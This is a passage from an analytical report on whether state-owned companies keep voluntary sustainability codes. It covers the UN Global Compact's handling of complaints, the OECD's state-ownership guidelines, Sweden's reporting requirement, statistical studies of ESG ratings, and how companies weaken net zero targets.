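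They then appealed to the board, and Moody-Stuart replied on 9 February with a different argument. He said that PetroChina had signed the Compact but did not operate in Sudan, while CNPC, its majority shareholder, did operate there but was not a signatory. He thought it was hard to hold a subsidiary responsible for what its majority shareholder did, so using the integrity procedure would be "premature". He conceded that this might seem legalistic. He added that part of the complaint was about the Chinese government as CNPC's ultimate owner, and that such issues were best left to talks between governments.

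Moody-Stuart is right that PetroChina could not order its parent out of Sudan, any more than a private subsidiary could. But a company's commitment under the Compact's rules covers its subsidiaries and not its owner, so a group can use the Compact's name while keeping its most contested business beyond the reach of complaints. A state can do this by enrolling its listed, internationally visible company and leaving the parent out. Private groups can do the same, but state ownership adds a diplomatic problem because responsibility ultimately lies with a government that belongs to the United Nations.

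Moody-Stuart promised that the board would discuss the case and review whether the procedure was clear enough. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Sir Mark Moody Stuart to NGOs regarding UN Global Compact* records that the board agreed to take up the complaint. In July 2009 the board shortened the time a company has to engage from three months to two. PetroChina remained a member despite the accusation of complicity in mass killing, and its March 2021 report still described it as a member that reported its progress on the ten principles. The Compact later delisted it as "Non-responsive".

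### What a filed report proves

The Compact states in its integrity policy that it has neither the mandate nor the resources to monitor how members perform, and a note beneath the reports in the register makes members responsible for their contents. A company meets its duty by submitting every required part on time, without having to show that its emissions fell or that its suppliers recognised a union. An outside assessment circulated by the United Nations concluded that the yearly report does not adequately monitor or verify whether members put the principles into practice.

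Petrobras shows how widely a company's reporting record can differ from its conduct. The Compact's tenth principle commits members to work against corruption. In 2014 Brazilian police began Operation Car Wash, an investigation that uncovered bribery among the company's senior executives. The UN Global Compact lists a report from Petrobras for 2014, 2015 and 2016, each graded "Advanced", the highest grade then in use. The grade described what the report covered, not whether the company was free of bribery. Petrobras reported faithfully in those years, but readers cannot tell from the register alone whether it was decoupling its promise from its conduct or trying, late, to put things right.

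Eskom's reports were graded "Advanced" in 2016 but "Learner", a lower grade, from December 2017 to January 2021. Readers could at least see that the company's reporting had become less thorough. The Compact has since abolished the grades, so it is now harder to tell a careful report from a perfunctory one in its register. Its honours are similarly limited because they measure participation. In 2021 it named Rosneft one of 37 "LEAD" companies, a status for the highest level of engagement with the Compact.

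One missed report proves little, since it may come down to a change of staff. Several years without a report suggest that nobody in charge cares much about membership, because filing takes a large company little effort. Even then, the company may have behaved no worse than before.

Testing whether membership changes behaviour requires information from outside the Compact. *The effectiveness of United Nations Global Compact (UNGC) participation* (2020), published by the Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship, summarises a study that counted negative environmental, social and governance incidents. Membership was associated with significantly fewer incidents at private firms, and the effect depended on the type of ownership. Incbident counts are the right kind of measure because a company cannot improve them by writing a better report. However, the finding does not settle the question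 for state-owned companies, because business research often uses "private" to mean only that a firm's shares are not traded on a stock exchange. By that definition, Equinor would count as public, like Shell, and the comparison would not take the Norwegian state's stake into account.

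## The OECD guidelines for state owners and surveys of their use

The OECD's guidelines on state ownership are for governments that own companies, rather than for the companies themselves. The Global Compact sets no requirements for the governments that own its members.

### Three versions of a non-binding text

The OECD first issued the guidelines in 2005 because some ministers interfered in their companies for political reasons, while others paid so little attention that managers could pursue their own interests. According to GUBERNA's *Twenty Years of OECD Guidelines for State-Owned Enterprises*, the OECD revised the text in 2015 partly in response to the spread of state-owned companies abroad and changing expectations about sustainability. Another review began in 2022, and ministers adopted the present version, the first with a chapter on sustainability, on 3 May 2024.

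A government that adheres to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024) agrees to "take due account" of the guidelines and to promote their use. The text sets out results and lets each government decide how to achieve them. It sets no penalty for a government that does nothing.

The main follow-up is a report to the OECD Council, its governing body, on how governments are applying the guidelines. The first is due in 2029, five years after the revision, with others at least every ten years after that. The OECD also reviews individual countries. By comparison, the Global Compact can remove a company within months of a missed report. The OECD acknowledges that after almost two decades governments still differ considerably in how far they follow the guidelines.

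### What the 2024 chapter asks of owners and boards

Under the sustainability chapter, a state that has sustainability goals should build them into the way it owns companies. This covers almost every government, because all the jurisdictions in the OECD's 2024 survey had made sustainability commitments, for example by endorsing the Paris climate agreement. The chapter's advice on boards, disclosure and responsible conduct applies whether or not the state has such goals.

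Suppose the owner of Norvik Power, the invented coal and gas company, follows the chapter. The ministry states in its ownership policy that state-owned power companies must help meet the national emissions goal. In regular meetings, officials tell Norvik's board what they expect. The board then chooses a target, such as halving emissions by 2030, and decides which plants to close. The ministry checks Norvik's progress and publishes it in a yearly report on all its companies. The guidelines reserve decisions such as plant closures for the board, not the minister, to limit political interference.

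According to the chapter's commentary, a board might make a long-term target credible by publishing interim targets, yearly figures and the steps it will take if it falls behind. The state should expect companies to have an independent reviewer check their sustainability reports and preferably their performance, a check that the Global Compact does not have.

Under the guidelines, an owner should revise its expectations openly, and only if the company's mission has changed fundamentally. But the sustainability chapter has no procedure for a board that wants to lower its own target. If Norvik's board moved its deadline to 2035, the ministry might object that this no longer met its expectations, provided those expectations were specific enough.

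A later guide, the OECD's *State-Owned Enterprises and Sustainability*, collects examples of how governments apply the chapter. Costa Rica sends its companies an annual letter of expectations, and Switzerland sets four-year objectives for individual companies. Finland tracks what share of its companies have committed to emissions targets based on climate science, and how much they emit per million euros. These examples are useful models, but they probably make state owners look better than they are. Idrizi, Irmscher and McMeekin prepared the guide from information that governments and selected companies volunteered, supplemented by desk research.

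In the guide's case study of EDF, France's state-owned electricity company, the OECD credits the French ownership agency's social-responsibility charter for its companies with helping to bring about a significant shift in EDF's strategy without interference in its operations. The evidence consists of further promises, namely EDF's statement of purpose, its aim of carbon neutrality by 2050 and its commitment to invest more in low-carbon energy. EDF also runs France's nuclear power stations, so it had good commercial reasons to favour low-carbon electricity without a charter.

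### What the trade unions wanted

The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), which represents unions at the OECD, criticised the draft revision in *OECD review of state-owned enterprises needs to aim higher* (2023) for giving less weight to social and environmental sustainability than to shareholders' interests. It wanted state-owned companies to be model employers that engage in collective bargaining and climate action whatever private companies do. It also wanted a clear statement that state-owned companies should apply the OECD's separate guidelines for multinational enterprises throughout their supply chains.

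The final text partly meets the supply-chain demand. Under its commentary, state-owned companies should observe standards of responsible conduct "along the entire supply chain" and implement the guidelines for multinationals "to the greatest extent possible". However, the commentary has less authority than the numbered guidelines, and the second phrase allows companies to do less.

TUAC was less successful on its other points. In the chapter, the OECD still tells governments to respect the rights of all shareholders when they set sustainability expectations. The commentary mentions collective bargaining as something a company might disclose and as one example of employee participation, but the chapter does not include a recommendation that companies engage in it. The OECD also warns governments not to use sustainability to justify distorting competition, which is hard to reconcile with a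 demand that state-owned companies do more than their rivals at public expense.

PRI, a UN-backed network of investors, argued in the consultation that active ownership should be part of a state owner's duties "rather than as a pure voluntary option". The final text says that the state should act as an active owner, but the guidelines are not binding, so they do not make this a duty.

### A complaints procedure for companies

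The OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, which TUAC wanted state-owned companies to follow, are also recommendations from governments, but they are about how companies should behave, whether state-owned or private. Unlike the guidelines for state owners, they have a complaints procedure.

Every government that adheres to the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises must set up an agency called a National Contact Point. According to the OECD, all its members and 14 other economies have adhered. Workers, local communities and others can bring a case to the agency if they believe a company has not observed the guidelines. The agency is not a court and does not replace one.

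A company does not sign these guidelines, so it cannot withdraw from them as it can from the Global Compact. The complaint procedure also covers conduct, so a union could complain that a state-owned company's supplier dismisses union members, even if the company has an excellent human rights policy and files every report on time. Complaints can therefore reveal decoupling that a survey of documents would miss. But they are a poor measure of how common decoupling is, because someone must first know about the problem and have the time and money to pursue a case.

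State ownership also creates a conflict of interest when a complaint concerns a company that the government owns, because one part of the state handles a case against another. Konisky and Teodoro expect regulators to be more lenient with public bodies for similar reasons, and a contact point has less power than a regulator.

### What 31 governments had done by 2022

Governments can endorse responsible ownership without telling their companies anything about it. A 2022 OECD report gives figures on how 31 jurisdictions applied climate policy to the companies they owned.

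| How climate policy applied to state-owned companies | Jurisdictions, out of 31 |
|---|---|
| General climate laws, policies or regulations | 31 |
| Climate policies explicitly applicable to state-owned companies | 12 |
| Policies, expectations or mandates for individual companies | 9 |
| Climate goals in the ownership policy | 8 |

Finland and Germany appear in all four categories, so at most 15 jurisdictions had either put climate goals in their ownership policy or set climate expectations for individual companies. At least 16 had done neither, although all had made international commitments on sustainability.

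The figures predate the 2024 guidelines, so they don't show that these governments broke them. They are best read as a baseline against which progress could be measured in the 2029 report. They may also understate what governments ask of their companies, since ministers can make requests informally, for example by telephone. But outsiders cannot check an informal request, and the next minister can withdraw it without anyone noticing.

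The 31 do not include China, which has most of the world's largest state-owned companies. The Chartered Secretary's *State Ownership and Sustainability in Asia* (2026) mentions a later OECD report, from May 2026, on ten Asian jurisdictions, including China, India and Viet Nam.

Even a clear ownership policy can conflict with how the government spends its money. The OECD observes that some governments with ambitious environmental goals still invest in high-carbon infrastructure or subsidise fossil fuels. In such cases, the budget is likely to have more influence than the ownership policy on what a state-owned company builds.

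### What listed companies disclose

The OECD also found that 92 per cent of 479 listed state-owned companies disclosed some sustainability information in 2022, but far fewer disclosed their greenhouse gas emissions in full.

Companies usually divide their emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers what a company emits directly, such as the carbon dioxide from Norvik's coal and gas plants. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, heat, steam or cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions along the chain from its suppliers to its customers. For an oil company, this includes the emissions from motorists burning its petrol, which usually far exceed those from its own wells and refineries.

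About 51 per cent of the 479 state-owned companies disclosed scope 1 and 2 emissions, and 23 per cent disclosed scope 3. The OECD compares them with all listed companies by market value instead of by number, which gives large companies more weight. Companies that disclosed scope 1 and 2 emissions made up 72 per cent of the market value of the state-owned group and nearly 80 per cent of the market value of all listed companies. The difference was much larger for scope 3, at 27 per cent against nearly 70 per cent.

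This comparison does not adjust for country or industry, so it does not show that state ownership makes companies secretive. A few very large companies can also strongly affect a figure that depends on market value. Gaps in disclosure still limit what outsiders can check. For example, they cannot tell whether an oil company has kept a promise to cut its scope 3 emissions if it never publishes them.

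A larger share of state-owned companies than of listed companies overall disclosed a target for cutting emissions. When companies are weighted by market value, however, the share is smaller for state-owned companies. The OECD infers that smaller state-owned companies are more likely to disclose targets. Publishing a target is also easier than publishing the emissions data needed to check it.

The sample covers only listed companies and dates from a period when much of this reporting was voluntary. The OECD notes that the European Union has since begun phasing in a law that requires large companies, including state-owned ones, to report on sustainability. As such laws spread, disclosure will be weaker evidence of a company's willingness to keep a voluntary code.

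### Sweden's reporting requirement

The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) publishes a voluntary standard for reporting on a company's social and environmental effects. In November 2007, the Swedish government required all its state-owned companies to use it, starting with the 2008 financial year, and to have the reports audited by an outside party. It was the first government in the world to require this.

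The instruction succeeded in getting most companies to report. According to the Swedish Government's *Annual report state-owned companies 2010*, 92 per cent of state-owned companies published a GRI-based report for 2010, compared with 30 per cent of the 100 largest listed companies. In a survey in spring 2010, 65 per cent of the state-owned companies said they had not worked with sustainability reporting before the requirement. The government's decision is by far the most likely reason for such a rapid change.

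Borglund, Frostenson and Windell (2010), in *Increasing responsibility through transparency*, sent questionnaires to the sustainability managers and chairmen of 49 of Sweden's 57 wholly or partly state-owned companies, mainly to find out whether anything besides the reports had changed. The response rate was 76 per cent for both groups, or about 37 companies. They also interviewed managers at nine companies, including the mining company LKAB and the national opera.

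More than half of the managers said the requirement had led to new procedures for following up their sustainability work, and 57 per cent largely or fully agreed that it had made high-quality reporting easier. However, 32 per cent said their company had done nothing about sustainability apart from producing the report, and only 24 per cent largely or fully agreed that they used the GRI indicators to run the business. The chairmen were more sceptical, and 91 per cent of them said the requirement had affected core operations moderately at most.

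Beyond changes to their reports, two-thirds of the companies said that their procedures had changed to some extent, most often on the environment and purchasing. One manager said that publishing a report made the company feel exposed to scrutiny, so it began to examine its suppliers. Another company wrote down its ethics policy for the first time. Forty-seven per cent of companies with no experience of sustainability reporting changed their policies, compared with 20 per cent of the others. One respondent complained that writing the report took time away from practical work on sustainability.

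The study is limited because the companies assessed themselves, there was no comparison group of private companies, and the requirement was only two years old. Borglund and colleagues expected changes in practice to take longer. The ministry that owned many of the companies also commissioned the study and commented on the questionnaires. Still, the modest result is easier to believe because the ministry would presumably have liked to hear that its policy worked, and sustainability managers have little reason to play down their own influence.

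It also looks like the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan describe, but a company that produced the report its owner demanded had kept that commitment. It would have decoupled only if it had also promised better conduct and not delivered it. Neither a questionnaire about reporting nor the reports themselves can establish that. *Sustainability disclosures of hybrid organizations* (Argento, Grossi and colleagues, 2019) scored the sustainability reports of 45 Swedish state-owned companies, but such a score measures how much a company discloses, and a company could raise it without changing anything else.

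### How an owner makes a voluntary code binding

Sweden has gone further by naming other codes in its ownership policy: the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, the ten principles of the Global Compact, and the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises. The policy's Swedish text says state-owned companies must "work actively" to follow such guidelines. Since 2020 the companies' annual meetings have adopted the relevant part of the policy. The Swedish Government's *Riksrevisionens rapport om hållbart företagande och styrning av de statligt ägda bolagen* (2021) explains that adoption makes this part a binding instruction to the board under company law.

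The board of a Swedish state-owned company has a legal duty to work towards the principles of the Global Compact, which remains voluntary for private Swedish companies. That duty leaves open what the board must do. Sweden's National Audit Office examined the system in 2021 and found that the government's ambitions focused more on processes for steering and monitoring companies than on concrete results. It considered the policy open to interpretation and recommended that the government explain which international guidelines applied and what they meant. The government replied that the policy was already clear and that each company was responsible for acquiring the expertise it needed.

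The auditors also wanted more regular monitoring. The government agreed it could improve and described its existing practice. Ministers or other political leaders meet each company's chairman and managers, and the company's sustainability targets are a compulsory agenda item. Officials had also found that companies with targets approved by the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks corporate climate targets against climate science, accounted for over 80 per cent of the direct emissions of all the state's companies in 2019. This is encouraging, but it does not show whether the companies are making progress towards their targets. The government added that several companies had revised their targets, which it took as a sign of development. A reader cannot tell whether a company strengthened or weakened its target without comparing the old and new versions.

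A state that owns all of a company's shares can pass this kind of instruction alone. A state that holds 5 or 10 per cent needs the votes of other shareholders, so it can ask the company to follow a code but cannot order it to. The OECD advises governments that own companies jointly with other shareholders to state their expectations openly, vote on them at shareholder meetings and treat the other owners fairly.

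Owners' instructions also affect what a company's record shows about its managers. Vattenfall, Sweden's state-owned power company, has been in the Global Compact since 2008. The ownership policy asks companies to follow the Compact's principles but does not tell them to join, so Vattenfall may well have stayed by choice. Leaving would be awkward, though, because its owner has endorsed those principles. Its long membership may reflect the Swedish state's views as much as those of Vattenfall's managers.

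The instruction lasts as long as the owner's policy does. The OECD's guidelines recommend that governments avoid changing their ownership policies too often and publish their reasons when they do. But the guidelines also suggest that reviews could follow the electoral cycle, which gives each new government an opportunity to remove a code it dislikes.

Sweden and Finland have so far kept their sustainability policies for state-owned companies through changes of government. Sweden's reporting requirement began under a centre-right government, and a Social Democratic one was still enforcing it in 2021. By then the wording was slightly looser, allowing companies to use GRI "or another international framework", but an independent audit was still required. Finland's 2020 ownership policy asked companies to take account of the national goal of carbon neutrality by 2035. The OECD reports that the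 2024 policy does too, although a right-wing government had replaced a left-wing one in between. Both countries had fairly broad political agreement on these aims, so their experience does not show what would happen under a government that opposed them. Such a government could simply delete a code from the ownership policy, leaving each company's board to decide whether the code was still worth the cost.

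## Statistical comparisons of state-owned and private firms

Borglund and colleagues' survey of Swedish state-owned companies included no private companies for comparison. Larger statistical studies cover thousands of companies of both kinds over several years and test whether state-owned ones score differently on some measure of responsibility. The largest international study finds that they score slightly higher on the environment. However, the advantage varies by region, and most of the evidence for it comes from ratings, which are an imperfect guide to how companies behave.

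### How such a study works

Researchers start with a table in which each row is one company in one year. A row contains a measure of responsibility, such as a rating, and records whether the company is state-owned. It also contains other facts that might affect the rating, such as the company's size, profits, country and industry. The researchers then fit an equation to the whole table:

score = b × state-owned + effects of size, profits and other traits + country effect + industry effect + remainder

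"State-owned" equals 1 for a state-owned company and 0 for any other, and b is its coefficient. If b is 3, the equation predicts that a state-owned company will score three points higher than a private one with the same country, industry and other listed traits.

This is an average, so many state-owned companies may still score below their private counterparts. It also doesn't prove that ownership caused the difference, because the remainder contains everything the researchers did not measure. For example, if newspapers scrutinize state-owned companies more closely and this improves their scores, b will include that effect.

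Chance also affects the estimates, so researchers report a standard error with each coefficient. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. Researchers call a coefficient statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so far from zero.

### How the mix of countries can create a gap

To see why the country effect is needed, suppose that 100 state-owned and 100 private companies have all adopted the same code. Some are in strict countries, where regulators and the press watch companies closely, and the rest are in less strict ones.

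| Location | State-owned companies that keep the code | Private companies that keep the code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict countries | 45 of 60 (75%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 5 points |
| Elsewhere | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 5 points |
| All countries | 53 of 100 (53%) | 26 of 100 (26%) | 27 points |

State-owned companies appear twice as reliable overall, but the gap within each group of countries is only 5 points. Most of the overall 27-point gap arises because 60 of the state-owned companies are in strict countries, where most companies of either kind keep the code, compared with only 20 of the private ones. If 60 of the 100 private companies had been in strict countries and the rates in each group had stayed the same, 48 would have kept the code (70 per cent of 60, plus 15 per cent of 40) instead of 26. Location therefore accounts for 22 points of the gap, and ownership can account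 for at most the other 5.

Even those 5 points are uncertain. If one more private company in the strict countries had kept the code, the private figure would have been 15 of 20, or 75 per cent, and the gap there would have disappeared.

The mix of countries can also hide a difference between state-owned and private companies. If most state-owned companies were in countries where few companies keep codes, they could look worse overall even if they did better than private companies in every country. This could easily happen, because many of the largest state-owned companies are Chinese and Chinese companies tend to have low environmental ratings.

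### The OECD's comparison of ratings

The OECD's *State-owned enterprises, sustainable finance and resilience* (2020) concludes that state-owned companies are more committed to sustainability than other firms, but that some industries and regions clearly lag. It uses ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. The OECD collected ratings for about 6,600 listed companies and counted 494 as state-owned because a state held more than 10 per cent of each.

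The state-owned companies had higher ratings on average, but the OECD calls the difference "not very big". They did clearly better than private companies in energy, telecommunications and technology, and to some extent in finance. They tended to do worse in services and most traditional industries. The OECD suggests that companies in industries of public interest may face more scrutiny and have more reputation to lose. It adds that national differences probably explain part of the pattern, because state-owned companies work in different industries from country to country.

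The data cannot separate these explanations. Of the 494 companies, 242 were Chinese, 87 European, 80 from other parts of Asia, 48 from the Persian Gulf and 37 from the rest of the world. The OECD considered the sample too small to divide by region and industry at once, so it compared each separately. The result is closer to the bottom row of the invented table than to the two rows above it.

The 10 per cent threshold is another weakness because it includes companies in which private shareholders hold almost 90 per cent of the shares and may make all the decisions. If such companies behave like private ones, including them would make any effect of state control look smaller. "Commitment" is also too strong a word for what ratings can show. In a note, the OECD describes its purpose more narrowly, as monitoring public perceptions of companies' performance.

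### Ratings in 44 countries

Hsu, Liang and Matos made a more careful comparison in *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement* (2021), later published in *Management Science* (2023). They studied 3,902 listed companies in 44 countries from 2004 to 2017, a total of 33,122 company-years. They counted a company as state-owned if a government held at least 25 per cent of the voting rights at every level of the ownership chain, or at least 25 per cent of the freely traded shares. The standard ownership database missed many cases, and checking annual reports and other sources by hand raised the number of state-owned company-years by about a third. In the end, 7.8 per cent of the sample was state-owned.

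The main measure was Thomson Reuters' environmental score, which rates each company from 0 to 100 against others in its industry worldwide. State-owned companies averaged 59.3 and other companies 53.0, a raw gap of 6.3 points. Controlling for country, industry and year widened the gap to 7.6 points, probably because 73 per cent of the Chinese companies were state-owned and companies in China averaged only 29.9, which pulled down the raw average for state-owned companies.

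The gap fell to 3.3 points when the researchers added controls for market value, debt, profitability, institutional investors and other traits, but it remained statistically significant. More than half of the 7.6-point difference was therefore associated with other characteristics of the companies.

Company size is likely to be one of the most important differences to account for when comparing state-owned and private firms. In an earlier draft with data up to 2014, Hsu, Liang and Matos (2018) estimated the effects of both assets and ownership. Their estimates imply that a company with twice the assets of another scored about 4.4 points higher, while state ownership added 2.5 points. Large companies may have better environmental programmes, but they also have more staff to document them, which could raise their scores.

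State-owned companies also had an advantage in two other agencies' ratings, though its size varied. The coefficient for state ownership was 0.64 on a scale of 0 to 10 with MSCI's 2016 ratings, and 1.8 on a scale of 0 to 100 with Sustainalytics' ratings. Finding an advantage in three agencies' ratings is better evidence than finding it in one, although all three agencies may rely on the same company reports.

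### Where the advantage appears

The 2018 draft also divided the companies by region and level of economic development.

| Companies compared | Coefficient on state ownership | Standard error | Company-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging markets | 4.0 | 1.8 | 3,558 |
| Developed countries | 1.6 | 1.9 | 25,332 |
| Latin America | 6.9 | 3.8 | 664 |
| Asia-Pacific | 5.2 | 2.4 | 8,882 |
| Europe | 0.3 | 2.2 | 8,437 |
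| Africa and the Middle East | −1.0 | 5.2 | 736 |
| North America | −3.9 | 3.7 | 10,171 |

State-owned companies had a statistically significant advantage in emerging markets and the Asia-Pacific region, and a less certain one in Latin America. The difference was not significant in developed countries, Europe, North America, or Africa and the Middle East, but ownership may still make a difference there. For developed countries, the range within two standard errors of the estimate is about −2 to +5, which includes the estimate for emerging markets.

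The OECD found that European state-owned companies had much higher ratings than those elsewhere, and suggested that European governments had implemented good ownership practices. But private European companies also tend to score well, and the draft found almost no difference between them and the state-owned ones. The high ratings of European state-owned companies may therefore have more to do with Europe than with state ownership.

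In the 2021 version of the study, the advantage appears mainly in countries with weak environmental regulation. Hsu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that governments use their companies to make up for weak laws. In the 2018 draft, however, they used different data and controls and found no significant link between regulation and the size of the advantage.

Some research on China differs from the results for emerging markets. *Partial privatisation and green innovation in China* (2024), which covers 36,072 company-years, found more green innovation where the state had reduced its ownership. *The moderating role of economic policy uncertainty* reports that state-owned companies had worse environmental performance, and that uncertainty about economic policy widened the gap during the COVID-19 pandemic. Innovation and overall ratings measure different things, so these results may not contradict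 each other, but they make it hard to claim that state ownership generally helps the environment.

### Why state-owned companies might score higher

Hsu and colleagues consider two explanations, which can both be true. Under the "social view", governments use their companies to deal with problems that markets neglect, such as pollution. Under the "agency view", poorly supervised managers spend the company's money on environmental projects that suit their tastes or improve their public image.

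Several results support the social view. The advantage is smaller at companies with more assets and sales abroad, where pollution affects another country's citizens. It comes from direct holdings by the company's own government. Hsu and colleagues found no similar advantage for holdings by foreign governments or by sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds). Companies with large private shareholders did not score higher either, so the advantage does not simply reflect having one powerful owner.

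The researchers also looked at how companies responded to unexpected events. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster in March 2011, the scores of state-owned companies around the world rose about 3.3 points more than those of other companies. The difference was greater among utilities, but only in countries with many nuclear reactors. State-owned companies in high-emission industries also raised their scores more after unusually hot weather. Because companies did not choose when these events happened, their responses are better evidence of cause and effect than a simple comparison. The evidence is not conclusive, however. Among 53 companies in the nuclear industry, the researchers found no significant difference between state-owned and private ones.

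Some evidence also supports the agency view. The environmental advantage of state-owned companies was greater when the chief executive was at least 60 or had been with the company for a long time, and smaller at better-governed companies. Hsu and colleagues conclude that some of the environmental effort reflects chief executives' personal aims. That part of the effort may end when the chief executive leaves.

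One test is directly relevant to the prediction that state-owned companies revise their codes after a change of government. In the year after a government moved from the centre or right to the left, state-owned companies' environmental scores improved by about 4 points more than those of other companies. After a move in the opposite direction, the change in scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. The first result is only weakly significant, but together the results suggest that a sympathetic government may raise state-owned companies' scores and that a less sympathetic one may not lower them again.

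Hsu and colleagues attribute this partly to growing public concern about the environment and partly to the cost of reversing investments, such as dismantling a production line for renewable energy products. The second reason applies less well to a code, because softening its wording costs a company almost nothing. A new government could therefore weaken a company's promises long before its environmental score changed.

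### Reports, ratings and conduct

Studies in this field often use "responsibility" for three different outcomes: publishing a report, receiving a good rating and changing what the company does. A company can achieve the first two without the third.

In *Corporate Social Responsibility Reporting in China: Symbol or Substance?*, Marquis and Qian (2014) examined how Chinese companies respond to government signals about what it considers appropriate. According to Dialogue Earth, only monitored firms produced substantive reports, and the rest were mainly symbolic. If state-owned companies publish more reports than private ones because the government wants them to, the higher number alone does not show that they are more responsible.

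Ratings depend on company reports, although they are meant to go further. The Thomson Reuters score draws on company reports, regulatory filings, company websites and responsibility reports, as well as campaign groups' websites and the news media. A company can therefore improve its rating by publishing more information, without changing its behaviour. The score also combines legal compliance with voluntary initiatives, so it cannot show how well a company keeps its voluntary promises.

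In the 2018 draft's list of the world's largest companies in 2010, BP has an environmental score of 89.9 out of 100, even though that was the year of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, when BP's well released vast quantities of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. A score covers many aspects of a company's work, and one disaster need not cancel all of them. But a study that relies on such scores could easily miss a serious failure, whether at a private company like BP or a state-owned one.

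Hsu and colleagues also examined emissions, which reflect conduct more directly, and found that state-owned companies emitted less carbon dioxide relative to their assets. This result rests on 15,931 company-years, fewer than half of the total, because the rest had no usable emissions figures. The ratio can also mislead, because a company with twice the assets of another has half the ratio even if both emit the same amount. State-owned companies had no statistically significant advantage on the part of the rating that measures efforts to reduce emissions and waste once all the controls were included.

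In the energy industry, the OECD found that state-owned companies had clearly higher ratings than private ones, but it also reports that they owned over half of the world's coal power plants and, as of 2017, were building or planning more than half of the new ones. Many of these coal companies are probably unlisted and so missing from the ratings. Owning coal plants does not by itself prove that a company broke a promise, since some governments require their companies to provide cheap, reliable electricity. The OECD also cites research that links state ownership to more investment in renewable power in OECD and G20 countries. A government can expand both kinds of power at once, so a rating that gives credit for renewable plants may be a poor measure of total emissions.

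Corruption records show a similar gap between reporting and conduct. Equinor reports faithfully to the Global Compact, but the OECD lists it among the companies sanctioned for violating the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids bribing foreign officials. All nine of France's largest state-owned companies have a code of ethics and an anti-corruption programme, but French law requires large companies to take such measures, so having them is not evidence that state-owned companies keep voluntary codes.

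### Companies that the state has just taken over

These studies suggest that listed companies long owned by a state have environmental ratings at least as good, on average, as those of similar private companies, and probably somewhat better in emerging markets. None of the studies follows a particular promise from one year to the next, so they cannot show how often such companies keep, weaken or drop their codes. The ratings studies also leave out wholly state-owned companies, like the invented Norvik Power, because their shares are not traded.

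Few companies moved into or out of state control during the period that Hsu and colleagues studied, so their main result mostly compares companies that were already state-owned with others that never were. The 3.3-point advantage is therefore not a good estimate for a private company that a state has just bought. To check whether governments keep clean companies and sell dirty ones, the researchers used each company's ownership in 2004 to predict its later scores, and state-owned companies still did better. This makes it less likely that recent sales and purchases explain the advantage, but the evidence still concerns the effects of long-term state ownership.

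The researchers also examined a situation closer to a takeover, in which the government's share of a company's freely traded stock had risen by at least 25 percentage points in a year. These companies' environmental scores then improved more than those of other companies, which suggests that a state purchase need not harm a company's environmental record.

This is weak evidence about codes, though, because some of these companies may already have been under state control and the test covers only one year of change. Hsu and colleagues also acknowledge that governments may buy companies that have already found good environmental solutions.

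Another difficulty is that the main equation compares state-owned and private companies with the same share of institutional investors, such as pension funds. A government that buys a company may replace many of those investors. In the 2018 draft, companies with more institutional investors tended to have higher environmental scores, although this result was only weakly significant. If losing these investors lowers the score, the coefficient on state ownership leaves out that loss, so the full effect of a takeover could be smaller than 3.3 points, or even negative.

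## Climate targets and joint industry pledges across many companies

A climate target is easier to track than the broad ratings that Hsu and colleagues studied, because it usually has a number, a date and a published text. The most common long-term target is net zero, in which a company promises to cut its greenhouse gas emissions and to remove from the atmosphere as much as it still emits.

The large datasets on climate targets mostly sort companies by country, industry and stock market listing rather than by owner. They still help in judging state-owned companies because they show how often companies of any kind weaken their targets. A state-owned company that weakens a target may only be doing what most of its private competitors do.

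### Targets in 2025 and 2026

Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) reports that 1,246 of 1,957 large listed companies (64 per cent) have a net zero target, up from 417 in 2020. Net Zero Tracker is a consortium of research groups that uses volunteers and software to search public documents for the targets of more than 4,000 governments and companies.

The table compares the latest results with the previous year's. The 63 per cent in the first row comes from Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025).

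| Listed companies | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a net zero target, all countries | 63% | 64% |
| With a net zero target, United States | 52% | 51% |
| With a net zero target, China | 23% | 28% |
| With an implementation plan, among those with a net zero target | 69% | 78% |
| Meeting all seven integrity criteria, among those with a net zero target | 7% | 11% |

The worst result is in the last row, which shows that only about 137 of the 1,246 companies with a target meet all seven of the consortium's minimum criteria. *A Distinctly Private Pursuit* (Lang, Hyslop and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report from the same consortium, discusses marks of quality that include interim targets, a published plan, coverage of all the company's emissions and openness about carbon credits, which companies buy to offset their own emissions.

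Many targets leave out a large part of a company's emissions. Sustainability Online's *64% of the world's largest companies have net-zero targets* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of company targets cover scopes 1 and 2, the emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy. Only 48 per cent fully cover scope 3, the emissions of suppliers and customers, and another 24 per cent cover part of it. These figures describe what companies promise, since Net Zero Tracker records scope 3 coverage as complete if the company claims it is.

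Of the governments and companies that the consortium follows, 92 per cent had the same or a similar kind of target as a year earlier. But a company can weaken its target considerably and still have a net zero target, so the researchers also checked the world's 50 largest listed companies for weaker milestones, narrower coverage and commitments reworded as aspirations. More of these companies had weakened or dropped targets than had strengthened them, mostly since 2024 and particularly in finance and in oil and gas. Both industries include some very large state-controlled companies as well as private ones, so the pattern by industry doesn't show which kind of company retreated.

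### How companies weaken a target

*Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (Tatlow, 2026) describes six changes that companies made quietly. The bank UBS delayed a target from 2025 to 2035 and wrote on page 44 of its sustainability report that it had "replaced" the old one. HSBC, another bank, moved its full net zero date from 2030 to 2050. Volvo changed its 2030 target from a 75 per cent cut to a cut of 65 to 75 per cent. It called this an adjustment, but it can now claim success at 65 per cent.

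Of the other three companies, Shell dropped a target for 2035, Wells Fargo dropped its scope 3 targets, and the American retailer Tractor Supply dropped all its climate targets. None of the six is state-owned, so quietly weakening a promise is not unique to governments and their companies.

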